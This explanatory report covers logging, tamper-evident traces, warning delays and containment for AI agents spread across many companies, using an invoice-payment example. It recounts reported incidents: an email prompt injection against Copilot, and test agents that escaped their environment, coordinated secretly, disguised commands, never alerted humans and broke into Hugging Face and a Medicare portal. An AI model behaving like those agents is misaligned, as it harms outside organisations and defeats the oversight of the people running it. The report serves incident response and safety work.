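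The parties also need common field names. If the vendor records a "tool" and the document-reading company a "function", software can't easily compare their entries. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, publishes conventions for generative AI. They give standard names to items such as the model requested, the tool called and the amount of text processed. By default, they leave out the content of prompts and tool results because it may be sensitive. The vendor's trace could therefore follow the conventions and show that the connector ran successfully, but contain no account number. The conventions also don't define business terms such as "payee account", so the parties would have to agree on those.

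The parties' clocks also have to be synchronized. If the bank's clock runs four seconds behind the vendor's, the transfer will seem to come before the order that caused it. Step identifiers, where they exist, show the correct sequence. Without them, an investigator has to match records by time and amount, and a clock error of even a minute could make this unreliable for a vendor with many customers.

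According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, when several agents are involved, whoever operates the software that coordinates them should keep the records coherent across organisations. In the invoice example, the vendor is the nearest equivalent to that operator. It can create the identifiers and write logging duties into its contract with the document-reading company, but it can't tell the bank what to log.

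### Identity, tampering and retention

A trace is useful as evidence only if its entries identify the right agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends recording which tools the agent actually used and how the parties managed identity when one delegated work to another. Outside companies often can't identify an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that only seven had published stable identifiers that a website could check. Six used labels that resembled those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

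Someone may also alter a log after it is written. An attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence if the agent can write to its own records. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a log that makes this harder. Each entry names the agent, the model, the time and the tool, and includes digests of the tool's inputs and of the previous entry. The organisation then signs the entry. If anyone edits an old entry or removes one from the middle, the digests no longer match.

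This chain alone would not reveal whether someone had removed the most recent entries. The organisation also holds the signing key, so it could rebuild the log with a different history. It can guard against both by regularly giving its latest digest to someone else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes BlockA2A, a system that places such records on a shared ledger with no single custodian, but notes that this does not solve the problem of matching one organisation's records to another's. Reid and colleagues add that a signature doesn't prove an action took place. It only commits the signer to that account of events, which is still useful in a dispute.

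Records also have to last until somebody needs them. Suppose the agent pays the bill on 1 March and the timber merchant first complains on 10 April. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic stored the text sent to and from its models for 30 days by default. A model provider with that policy would have deleted its copy by the end of March. Anthropic kept text for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies, but a misdirected payment wouldn't count as one. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

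Ezell and colleagues recommend a standard retention period that developers extend when an investigation begins. They suggest a longer period from the start for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases, such as the invoice agent. The easiest improvement is probably for all parties to keep records for the same length of time, since one party's two-year archive may be of little use if another deletes its records after 30 days.

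### How many tasks can anyone reconstruct?

Small gaps in each party's records add up quickly. Suppose a full reconstruction of a task needs records from the firm, the vendor, the document-reading company, the cloud host and the bank. For 90% of tasks, each party has a usable record, one it made, kept and can link to the task. If the gaps are independent, the chance that all five have a usable record of a given task is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Out of 1,000 payment tasks, around 410 would lack at least one usable record.

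| Usable records at each of five parties | Tasks with all five records |
|---|---|
| 90% each, gaps independent | 59% |
| 90% each, gaps always on the same tasks | 90% |
| 90% each, gaps never on the same task | 50% |
| 98% each, gaps independent | 90% |
| 99% at four parties, 50% at one, gaps independent | 48% |

In practice, gaps are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, if the harness fails to create an identifier, all five parties lose the link for the same task. The last row shows that one careless supplier can matter more than four careful ones, so the vendor should usually improve the worst records first.

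Some questions can be answered without all five records. An investigator needs only the vendor's and the firm's records to find out whether the connector or the ledger supplied the wrong number, and would have both for 81% of tasks. But the percentages cover all tasks, and the tasks that go wrong may well have poorer records. A program that crashes may never write its last entry, and an attacker has good reason to delete entries.

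### What investigators need and what they can get

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into flaws in the system's design, conditions around the task, and errors in how the agent handled the task. The faulty connector would be one of the conditions around the task. To test such explanations, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system (with access to it in serious cases), and details of the tools.

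Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include redacted logs, the exact version of the model and the agent, and each tool's version, abilities and access requirements. In case an investigator asks, companies should also keep the complete inputs and outputs of every part of the agent, a history of changes, any errors, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. The record should also include the digest of every package the agent depends on, because Corelight's tests of pinned tool servers showed that a version number is not enough.

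The framework's only worked case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that the software around the model had failed to filter the email or the reply. They could not establish whether the model had failed to distinguish the instructions from the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those explanations call for different repairs. An investigator would need the logs, the model's written reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences to choose between them. The written reasoning is uncertain evidence, because it doesn't always reflect how the model produced its output.

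The framework is a proposal, and the paper does not test it on a complete set of records. It does show how much information outsiders lack, and the AI Agent Index suggests that this is normal. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items about each of the 30 agents, using public documents, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents. A second researcher reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

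The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 items. The gaps were much worse for safety, where 135 of 240 items were blank. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 agents, and 23 agents had no information about testing by outsiders. For business agents, the category closest to the invoice agent, 66% of the safety items were blank.

The Index also covers what users can see of an agent's work. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions and visible reasoning, and six gave only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether customers could monitor individual tasks.

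A blank entry means the researchers found no public information, but a paying customer may receive more under contract. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes the findings as a snapshot from 31 December 2025, so they are a year old, and several of the products have probably changed since. Still, a furniture maker choosing an agent would have had to start from the same public documents.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulties described by practitioners at three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in April and May 2025. Federal staff attended one (33 people), outside experts another (26), and a wider group of companies and researchers the largest (157). These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. NIST staff took notes, and two reviewers sorted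 the remarks by theme, together with excerpts from 87 papers.

Participants had trouble with logging across distributed infrastructure, where no single place holds all the records. They also said they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data, and asked how information about a system should pass up and down the supply chain. Some questions concerned responsibility, such as one participant's "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The report lists this as an open question.

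The NIST study collects expert opinion, so it can't show how often these problems occur or how much harm they cause. Comparatively few of the remarks concerned infrastructure, the category that includes fragmented logging. That could be because the problem is minor, or equally because of who attended. The study is useful here because people from many parts of the industry, including model developers, computing providers and deployers, reported lacking information that someone else held.

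### From seeing a problem to stopping it

Preventing the next wrong payment would take more than better records. In a July 2026 study from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. They found that developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect knowledge and observation.

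Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory shows why observation matters. Scientists there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to stand for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed the steps. An invoice agent could likewise pay the right amount for the wrong reason, and the firm wouldn't notice until the shortcut failed on a later bill.

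But a complete record may be too long to use. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the furniture maker's agent produced that much for each of 1,000 payments a month, reading everything would take about 500 hours. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to highlight the few signs that a user can act on. For a payment, a one-line warning that the account number differs from the one on the bill would be more useful than the full log.

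In a chain of companies, the four conditions may all be met, but not at the same company. The vendor's engineer can see that the connector and the document reader returned different account numbers, but doesn't know which one belongs to the merchant. The firm's bookkeeper knows the merchant's number but never sees the trace. The bank can hold the transfer but has no reason to. Sharing the trace with all three would help only if one of them also had the job of checking it and the authority to stop the payment. The check would also have to be quick, because a euro instant transfer normally arrives within ten seconds. A log that the vendor sends every night would arrive too late to prevent such a payment, though it could help explain it afterwards.

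Controls can also be too broad. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A bookkeeper who doubts one bill might reasonably hesitate to halt all the firm's payments.

More information can even leave a person worse off. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. If the vendor gives the bookkeeper access to every trace, the vendor can later say that the bookkeeper had the evidence and missed it. To prevent this, Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure rights to logs and independent review before they adopt an agent, and give the people who oversee it enough time, training and authority.

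This evidence comes mainly from interviews and close observation of scientists who were testing agents, so it doesn't measure how often oversight fails. The scientists also had unusual advantages, because they understood the task, could examine the outputs and logs, and could run the task again. The argument for earlier and simpler warnings is stronger for a firm that has sent €4,200 to a stranger, because running the task again won't undo the payment.

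### Privacy, trade secrets and security

A full trace of the timber bill would contain the merchant's bank details, staff names, the prices the firm pays, the vendor's private instructions to the model and possibly details of access tokens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that such a log is a valuable target for attackers. It suggests encrypting individual fields, limiting access to stated purposes and controlling how long companies keep the data, but says these measures need further work before they suit logs that several organisations must combine.

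Removing names from logs may not be enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user. They also report that privacy promises to business customers may prevent a provider from sharing logs, and that companies have little incentive to publish unflattering information. Ezell and colleagues add that unclear liability discourages companies from documenting incidents thoroughly. For example, a vendor may prefer sparse logs if detailed ones could prove that its connector was at fault.

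The parties can reduce these conflicts by sharing less than the full trace. For example, each party could keep its own log and, if something goes wrong, hand over only the entries for that task. This exposes little, but it fails if the records are deleted before anyone suspects a fault. A contract could therefore require suppliers to preserve records before the parties agree on who may read them. Once the firm sent a task's identifier, the suppliers would have one day to exempt the matching entries from deletion.

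Summaries reveal patterns that no single customer could notice. Suppose the vendor has 300 customers and finds that, since the connector's latest release, the account number has changed between the bill and the payment for 12 of them. Each of the 12 might see only one odd payment, but the vendor can see from the total that the release is the likely cause. Reid and colleagues propose similar shared monitoring for agents from different organisations, combining data from all participants. However, a summary can't explain any particular payment, and averaging can hide a common fault if the categories are too broad.

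A trusted third party, such as an auditor, could compare records without the companies showing them to one another. It may not even need to see the account number:

1. The firm, the vendor, the document-reading company and the bank agree on a secret key that the auditor doesn't have.
2. Each uses the key to turn the account number in its own record into a digest, and sends the auditor the digest with the task's identifier.
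3. The auditor finds one digest for the ledger and the document reader's result, and a different one for the connector's result and the bank transfer.
4. The auditor concludes that the number changed at the connector.

Without the key, anyone could test likely account numbers until one produced the same digest. The parties must also write the number in exactly the same way, since an extra space would change the digest. The log described in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* would not support this comparison, because it takes one digest of all a tool's inputs together, and a ledger lookup and a bank transfer have different inputs. The method also works only for facts that should stay the same from one step to the next. To judge whether the firm should have bought the oak, the auditor would have to read the records, and someone would have to pay for the auditor's time.

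### Pooling information at the EU AI Office

A public body could play this role for many companies at once. One proposal is to pool information at the EU AI Office, where providers of the most capable models must already report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues compare three groups that could hold incident data. Civil society groups run databases that cover many developers but depend largely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Developers have the detailed logs but little incentive to share what they find. Governments can demand information and combine it across companies, but their staff may lack the expertise to analyse it.

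A lack of expertise is a serious obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical knowledge and costly investment that governments are struggling to provide. They also think occasional checks by regulators are poorly suited to systems that act continuously. A pool would give the Office more information but also add to the same staff's workload.

Its coverage would also be uneven, because many agents and tool suppliers fall outside the Office's supervision and nobody has to report an error like the misdirected €4,200. A central store of full traces would attract attackers and hold competing firms' business secrets in one place.

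Companies may be reluctant to report problems to a body that can fine them. In American aviation, voluntary safety reports therefore go to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes identifying details before others use the reports. The EU could similarly have a separate organisation receive reports and pass general findings to the AI Office and national authorities, though regulators might then learn less about which company was at fault.

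Pooling short incident summaries seems more practical than pooling traces. Each party could keep its original records, under a duty to preserve them. An entry for the faulty connector would need only the package's name, the digest of the bad release, the type of error and the date. Any other vendor could then check whether it had installed the same release, without learning anything about the furniture maker or its suppliers.

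## Why do warnings reach the right organisation late?

A summary of a faulty release helps other vendors only if they receive it before their agents make more payments. In 2026, several warnings about AI agents took weeks to reach an organisation that needed them, although somebody already had the evidence. Much of the delay occurred inside the company that ran the agents, before it told anyone else.

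A control line, the path from a warning to someone able and authorised to act on it, can break in at least four ways. The faulty ledger connector could cause any of them:

- Nobody recognises the signal. The vendor's log contains two different account numbers for the timber merchant, but it lists both tool calls as successful, so no alert goes out.
- Nobody knows who is affected. The volunteer finds the mistake in the code but has no list of the firms that installed it.
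- No duty or contact exists. The vendor spots the wrong payment at eleven at night, but its contract doesn't oblige it to tell the furniture maker, and the only address it has is a general inbox.
- Nobody has authority to decide. The vendor's engineer gets through to the furniture maker's bookkeeper, but neither of them may halt the firm's payments.

Warnings arrive late for different reasons, and each needs its own remedy. Better monitoring doesn't help a volunteer who can't identify users to warn them, and an engineer who thinks nothing is wrong has no reason to use a list of phone numbers.

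### The OpenAI–Hugging Face response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The table shows the response, based mainly on an OpenAI technical report from that August.

| Date | What happened | Days since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders trace it to a test of hacking skills, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 0 |
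| 5 July | After an outage late on 4 July, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of a package server. They take it offline | 8 |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in the server's software to its maker, JFrog | 9 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber security tests | 10 |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | 14–16 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | 19 |
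| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | 20 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 22 |
| 20 July | The two companies match credentials and account names | 23 |

The alert of 27 June reached people who could investigate it, and they discovered that agents were using the package server to exchange messages. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have dismissed the suspicious activity as part of the exercise, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking.

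Around 26 May, another OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When responders dealt with the outage about 40 days later, the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

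Stopping the run on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and rebuilt it with protections against the flaw it had found, but by 8 July agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. A halt would probably have helped only if it had lasted until somebody understood that the agents were working together.

The notice to JFrog took about a day. OpenAI knew which product had the flaw and who made it, and software companies are used to receiving such reports. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes for a later version of the software that credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. But a vulnerability report is about a flaw in a product, and the sender can write one without asking whose systems its agents may have reached.

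Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came just under 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-based alert system with detecting the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its weekend cover had been slower.

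Hugging Face then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. A smaller victim without that option might have taken much longer to work out what had happened.

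When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was a system of AI agents but not which model powered it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, or the same day according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. For about three days, the two companies were in contact without either recognising that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

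OpenAI and Hugging Face had a working contact but no obvious reason to compare records. Hugging Face's post didn't include any account names or addresses that another company could look for in its logs. Hugging Face may have had good reason to withhold them, since it had just reported the intrusion to law enforcement. But OpenAI knew that its own agents had taken over a server earlier that month, and it could have searched its test records as soon as it read that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

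OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert of 19 July was about agents' actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which were not part of that attack. It came eight days and seven hours after agents first obtained Hugging Face's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. After the 19 July alert, responders began stopping the tests within five hours and 34 minutes.

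The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another online service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. Once the companies had specific evidence to compare, they connected the two incidents within a day. This was a week after the agents' last action at Hugging Face and four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

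### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI let outside researchers examine many of the agents' records. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. Anyone monitoring the server for unusual use could have seen this activity.

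OpenAI also had a tool that could probably have recognised the danger, but it had not been using it on these tests. The tool was the automatic reviewer from its commercial products. After the incident, OpenAI ran the reviewer on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI knew that these records contained an attack, so the check doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary tests.

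Automatic review can also miss things. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read much of them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agent under review had disguised some of its commands, although only on a small scale.

A company can't yet count on an agent to report what other agents are doing. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to warn a human, although at least three considered it in their written reasoning.

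METR's review concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It doesn't explain why the warnings were late, and it did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs. The account of the decision on 27 June, and of most of what OpenAI did after 13 July, therefore comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

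### The Medicare statistics portal

A warning to the Australian government took much longer. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's warning reached Services Australia, which runs the portal, in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

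| Stage | Australian dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival until someone at Services Australia saw it | 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours |
| From then until the Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials knew | 11 to 19 September | About 7½ days |

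The agent broke in between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, eastern Australian time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June. He probably did so because it was still 18 June in much of the world.

The process took about 92 days, 83 of them before OpenAI sent its email. Apparently nobody recognised the signal for up to 54 days. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of what it called billions of evaluation and training runs.

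The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI's security team had a written record of the incident. The company may have spent some of that time establishing what the agent had reached. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. But it could have sent a short, unconfirmed warning in August and the details later. Albanese said publicly that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

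OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security reports from the public (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026). Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox only once a day. A phone call to the centre might have saved more than a day.

Services Australia then confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, five days after the email arrived. The news took another four days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Some of this time was probably spent on sensible checks, and the agency had begun securing the portal before they were finished. The messages also show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, a worry that an agreed publication date would have prevented.

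The list of affected organisations was still uncertain two weeks after the email. On 24 September, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. The agent had also tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When an agent approaches several organisations during one task, a warning to one doesn't reach the others unless somebody reviews the agent's whole record.

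### Notices from outside evaluators

Developers also depend on warnings from the organisations that test their models. OpenAI (2026) described two such warnings on 4 August.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a cyber security test on 25 July with models from OpenAI and another developer. Three days later, its monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour, but it did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days after detection. OpenAI published its account the next day.

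AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved OpenAI's model, and in one of those the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Neither developer's records would have been enough to explain that event, but AISI could connect the two agents' actions because it was running both models.

The other warning came from Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. It told OpenAI on 29 July that models had broken into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target of a test. OpenAI does not give the date of the test, so it is unclear how long the warning took. Irregular has also told other developers about related incidents in the same test environment.

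AISI could act within an hour because it recognised the signal, controlled the test and needed no permission to stop it. Its six-day delay in telling OpenAI therefore did no further harm in that test, but it could have mattered if another tester had been running the same model under similar conditions that week. Both notices also came within two weeks of OpenAI's public admission of its part in the Hugging Face attack, when testers were probably paying closer attention than usual.

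### Tests and ordinary deployment

All of these incidents happened during training or testing. OpenAI had removed some safeguards from the models that attacked Hugging Face, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the Medicare agent also lacked the usual protections. The incidents therefore can't show how often a business's invoice agent would break into another organisation's systems. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking test, and reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

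A deployer may learn more from the delays than from the attacks, but tests also differ from normal use in how warnings are passed on. OpenAI ran the models that attacked Hugging Face, the software around them and many of the machines. It held the agents' records and could stop the tests without interrupting a customer's business. As many as eight parties hold the invoice agent's records, and stopping that agent delays payments to suppliers.

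Ordinary deployment also has some advantages over the tests. OpenAI's products already include the automatic reviewer that the tests lacked, and a timber merchant who hasn't been paid will eventually complain, although a victim that doesn't know an agent has been in its systems can't. Faults that cause a visible loss may therefore be found sooner in normal use than they were in the tests, but silent ones, such as a tool that copies data to a stranger, could take just as long or longer.

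### Passing a warning on

Suppose a security researcher discovers that the ledger connector's new release replaces suppliers' account numbers. The volunteer, the registry, the vendor, the furniture maker and the bank each need eight hours to read the warning, check it, act on it and pass it on. If the warning passes from one to the next, the last of them finishes after 5 × 8 = 40 hours. If the researcher tells all five at once, they all finish after eight.

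The furniture maker is fourth in line, so it acts after 32 hours in the first case and after eight hours in the second. If its agent sends 1,000 payments a month at a steady rate, it will send about 44 in 32 hours and about 11 in eight hours.

The difference grows when one party is slow. The slow volunteer in the table takes 36 hours, about as long as OpenAI's email waited at Services Australia.

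| How the warning travels | Furniture maker has acted | All five have acted |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 32 hours | 40 hours |
| All at once | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| One after another, with a slow volunteer | 60 hours | 68 hours |
| All at once, with a slow volunteer | 8 hours | 36 hours |
| In two rounds, through the vendor | 16 hours | 16 hours |

The researcher usually can't tell everyone at once, because only the vendor knows which firms use its agent. It is more realistic for the researcher to tell the volunteer, the registry and the vendor first, and for the vendor then to tell the furniture maker and its bank. This works only if the vendor has an up-to-date record of which release each customer has, and a contact for each customer.

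Telling everyone at once also creates more work. Suppose researchers send 20 warnings a month and only two are real. If all five parties check every warning, they do 100 checks. If the volunteer checks all 20 first and passes only the two real ones to the other four parties, the total is 20 + (2 × 4) = 28. But when the volunteer wrongly dismisses a real warning, nobody else hears of it. Something similar seems to have happened inside OpenAI on 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and decided it didn't justify stopping the run.

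A reasonable compromise is to pass on serious warnings immediately, mark them as unconfirmed, and ask only for precautions that are easy to undo. For example, the furniture maker could hold any payment to a new account number for a day and let the rest go through.

Forwarding warnings faster has limited value if the first party is slow to recognise or report the problem. If Services Australia had read OpenAI's email the moment it arrived, the Medicare warning would still have taken about 90 days to reach the Prime Minister's office, instead of 92.

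### OpenAI's escalation plan

In its August report, OpenAI announced that it would centralise its response to incidents. It is extending its incident plan with a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The protocol will set severity levels and list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also name the teams that must take part and specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

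This protocol would probably have made a difference on 27 June. Responders had found agents coordinating without permission, which is one of the listed triggers, so they would have had to escalate the finding even if it seemed normal for a hacking test. A particular person would then have had to decide whether to stop the run, and later whether to approve the restart on 7 July. A central team might also have connected the alert with what another team had seen in May.

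The plan targets the right internal weaknesses, because in the cases with a known timeline, OpenAI took longer to recognise a problem or decide what to do about it than to contact the victim. However, a list of triggers covers only behaviour that somebody has thought to include, and OpenAI says that agents can behave in new ways. If the triggers are too broad, the central team will have the same difficulty as the five parties checking 20 warnings a month.

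The plan offers much less for warnings that pass between organisations. It provides for notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but the published outline sets no deadline for sending them and doesn't require finding a contact who will read them promptly. It also doesn't explain how an outsider's report would trigger an escalation inside OpenAI.

The Medicare case was an early test. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, and the company published its plan on 26 August. It emailed Services Australia 15 days after that, at a public inbox. The protocol was still in development, so this case doesn't prove that it will fail. But OpenAI had already publicly acknowledged missing early signals in the Hugging Face case, which gave it a strong reason to act quickly.

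Developers will probably keep discovering incidents late. Vuksan cites the Medicare case in calling for prompt disclosure across the industry, and notes that Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in the summer and a fourth in September after a wider review. Each review of old records may identify another organisation that needs a warning, possibly one that has never dealt with the developer.

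In its August notice about its outside testers, OpenAI said it would review how it works with them and set up clearer processes for notification and escalation. This comes closer to a remedy for late warnings between organisations, because OpenAI and its testers can agree on contacts and deadlines before a test begins. But Hugging Face and Services Australia had no part in the tests that harmed them, so such an agreement would not have given either one a contact or a deadline.

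A developer could still help such organisations, without signing an agreement with each of them, by searching its own recent runs for a connection whenever anyone credibly reports an attack by unidentified AI agents. Under that rule, OpenAI would have searched its records after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, three days before an unrelated alert led it to do so.

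## Who can stop the harm and repair it?

Suppose the warning about the ledger connector has reached both the Dublin furniture maker and its vendor. They have to prevent more wrong payments, get the software repaired and try to recover the €4,200. This takes seven steps, and no single party can carry out all of them.

| Step | Who can do it | If that party is absent or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause the agent | The vendor, or the firm if the product has a switch | The firm withdraws the agent's permission at the bank |
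| 2. Cancel its access | The service that issued each token, usually at the firm's request | The token works until it expires, unless the service that receives it starts refusing it |
| 3. Isolate the connector | The vendor, on the machines it rents | The cloud host can suspend the vendor's account, which stops everything else the vendor runs there |
| 4. Find every affected user | The vendor, for its own customers; probably nobody, for the connector's other users | Public notices, which some users never read |
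| 5. Correct the cause | The volunteer, or the vendor in its own copy | The vendor removes the connector or maintains it alone |
| 6. Reverse the effects | The firm, in its ledger; the receiving bank and the stranger, for the money | A claim in court |
| 7. Approve the restart | The vendor for the software, the firm for its payments | Staff pay the bills by hand |

Several parties can stop the payments. If the vendor doesn't respond, the firm or the bank can still cut off the agent's access to the account. Fewer parties can take the later steps, because only the vendor knows which of its customers have the bad release, and only the receiving bank and the stranger can send the money back.

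The steps usually finish in this order, but some should start early. Recovering the money may take weeks, but the firm should call its bank within minutes because the stranger can spend it. The vendor should copy its logs and the faulty release before it replaces anything, or it may never find out who else was affected.

### What keeps running after a pause

Pausing the agent stops the harness from asking the model for another step, but work the agent has already handed to other programs continues. The agent may have scheduled a bank transfer for Monday, or queued ten payments for a separate program at the vendor to send. Someone has to find and cancel each of these. A pause can also leave a task half done. If the connector has marked an invoice as paid but the transfer was never sent, the ledger is wrong, and the firm may not notice until the supplier complains.

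A registry also cannot uninstall a bad package from users' machines or replace their exposed passwords and keys. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, the tool server that turned harmful after a clean history, contained one added line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* puts its downloads at 1,500 a week and lists invoices among the emails it copied. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* advised users to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

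Pausing an agent also leaves its access tokens valid, so anyone who has copied one can still use it. Since the July release of the Model Context Protocol, a tool server has no session with the agent that someone could close, so cutting off a thief depends mainly on invalidating the token.

### 1,800 more calls

Many access tokens are signed documents that a service can check without contacting anyone. The service accepts a call if the token's signature is valid and the token has not expired, so a cancelled token still works until it expires.

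Suppose an intruder copies a new token that is valid for 60 minutes, and the furniture maker cancels it immediately. If the ledger checks only the expiry time, the intruder can keep calling the ledger for the full hour. At one call every two seconds, that is 1,800 calls. If each call returns one supplier's record, the intruder could probably copy the firm's whole supplier list.

| How the ledger learns of the cancellation | Longest delay | Further calls |
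|---|---|---|
| It doesn't, and the token lasts 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 1,800 |
| It doesn't, and the token lasts 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 300 |
| It asks the identity service, but reuses each answer for a minute | 1 minute | 30 |
| It receives a notice after 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 |
| It asks the identity service about every call | None | 0 |

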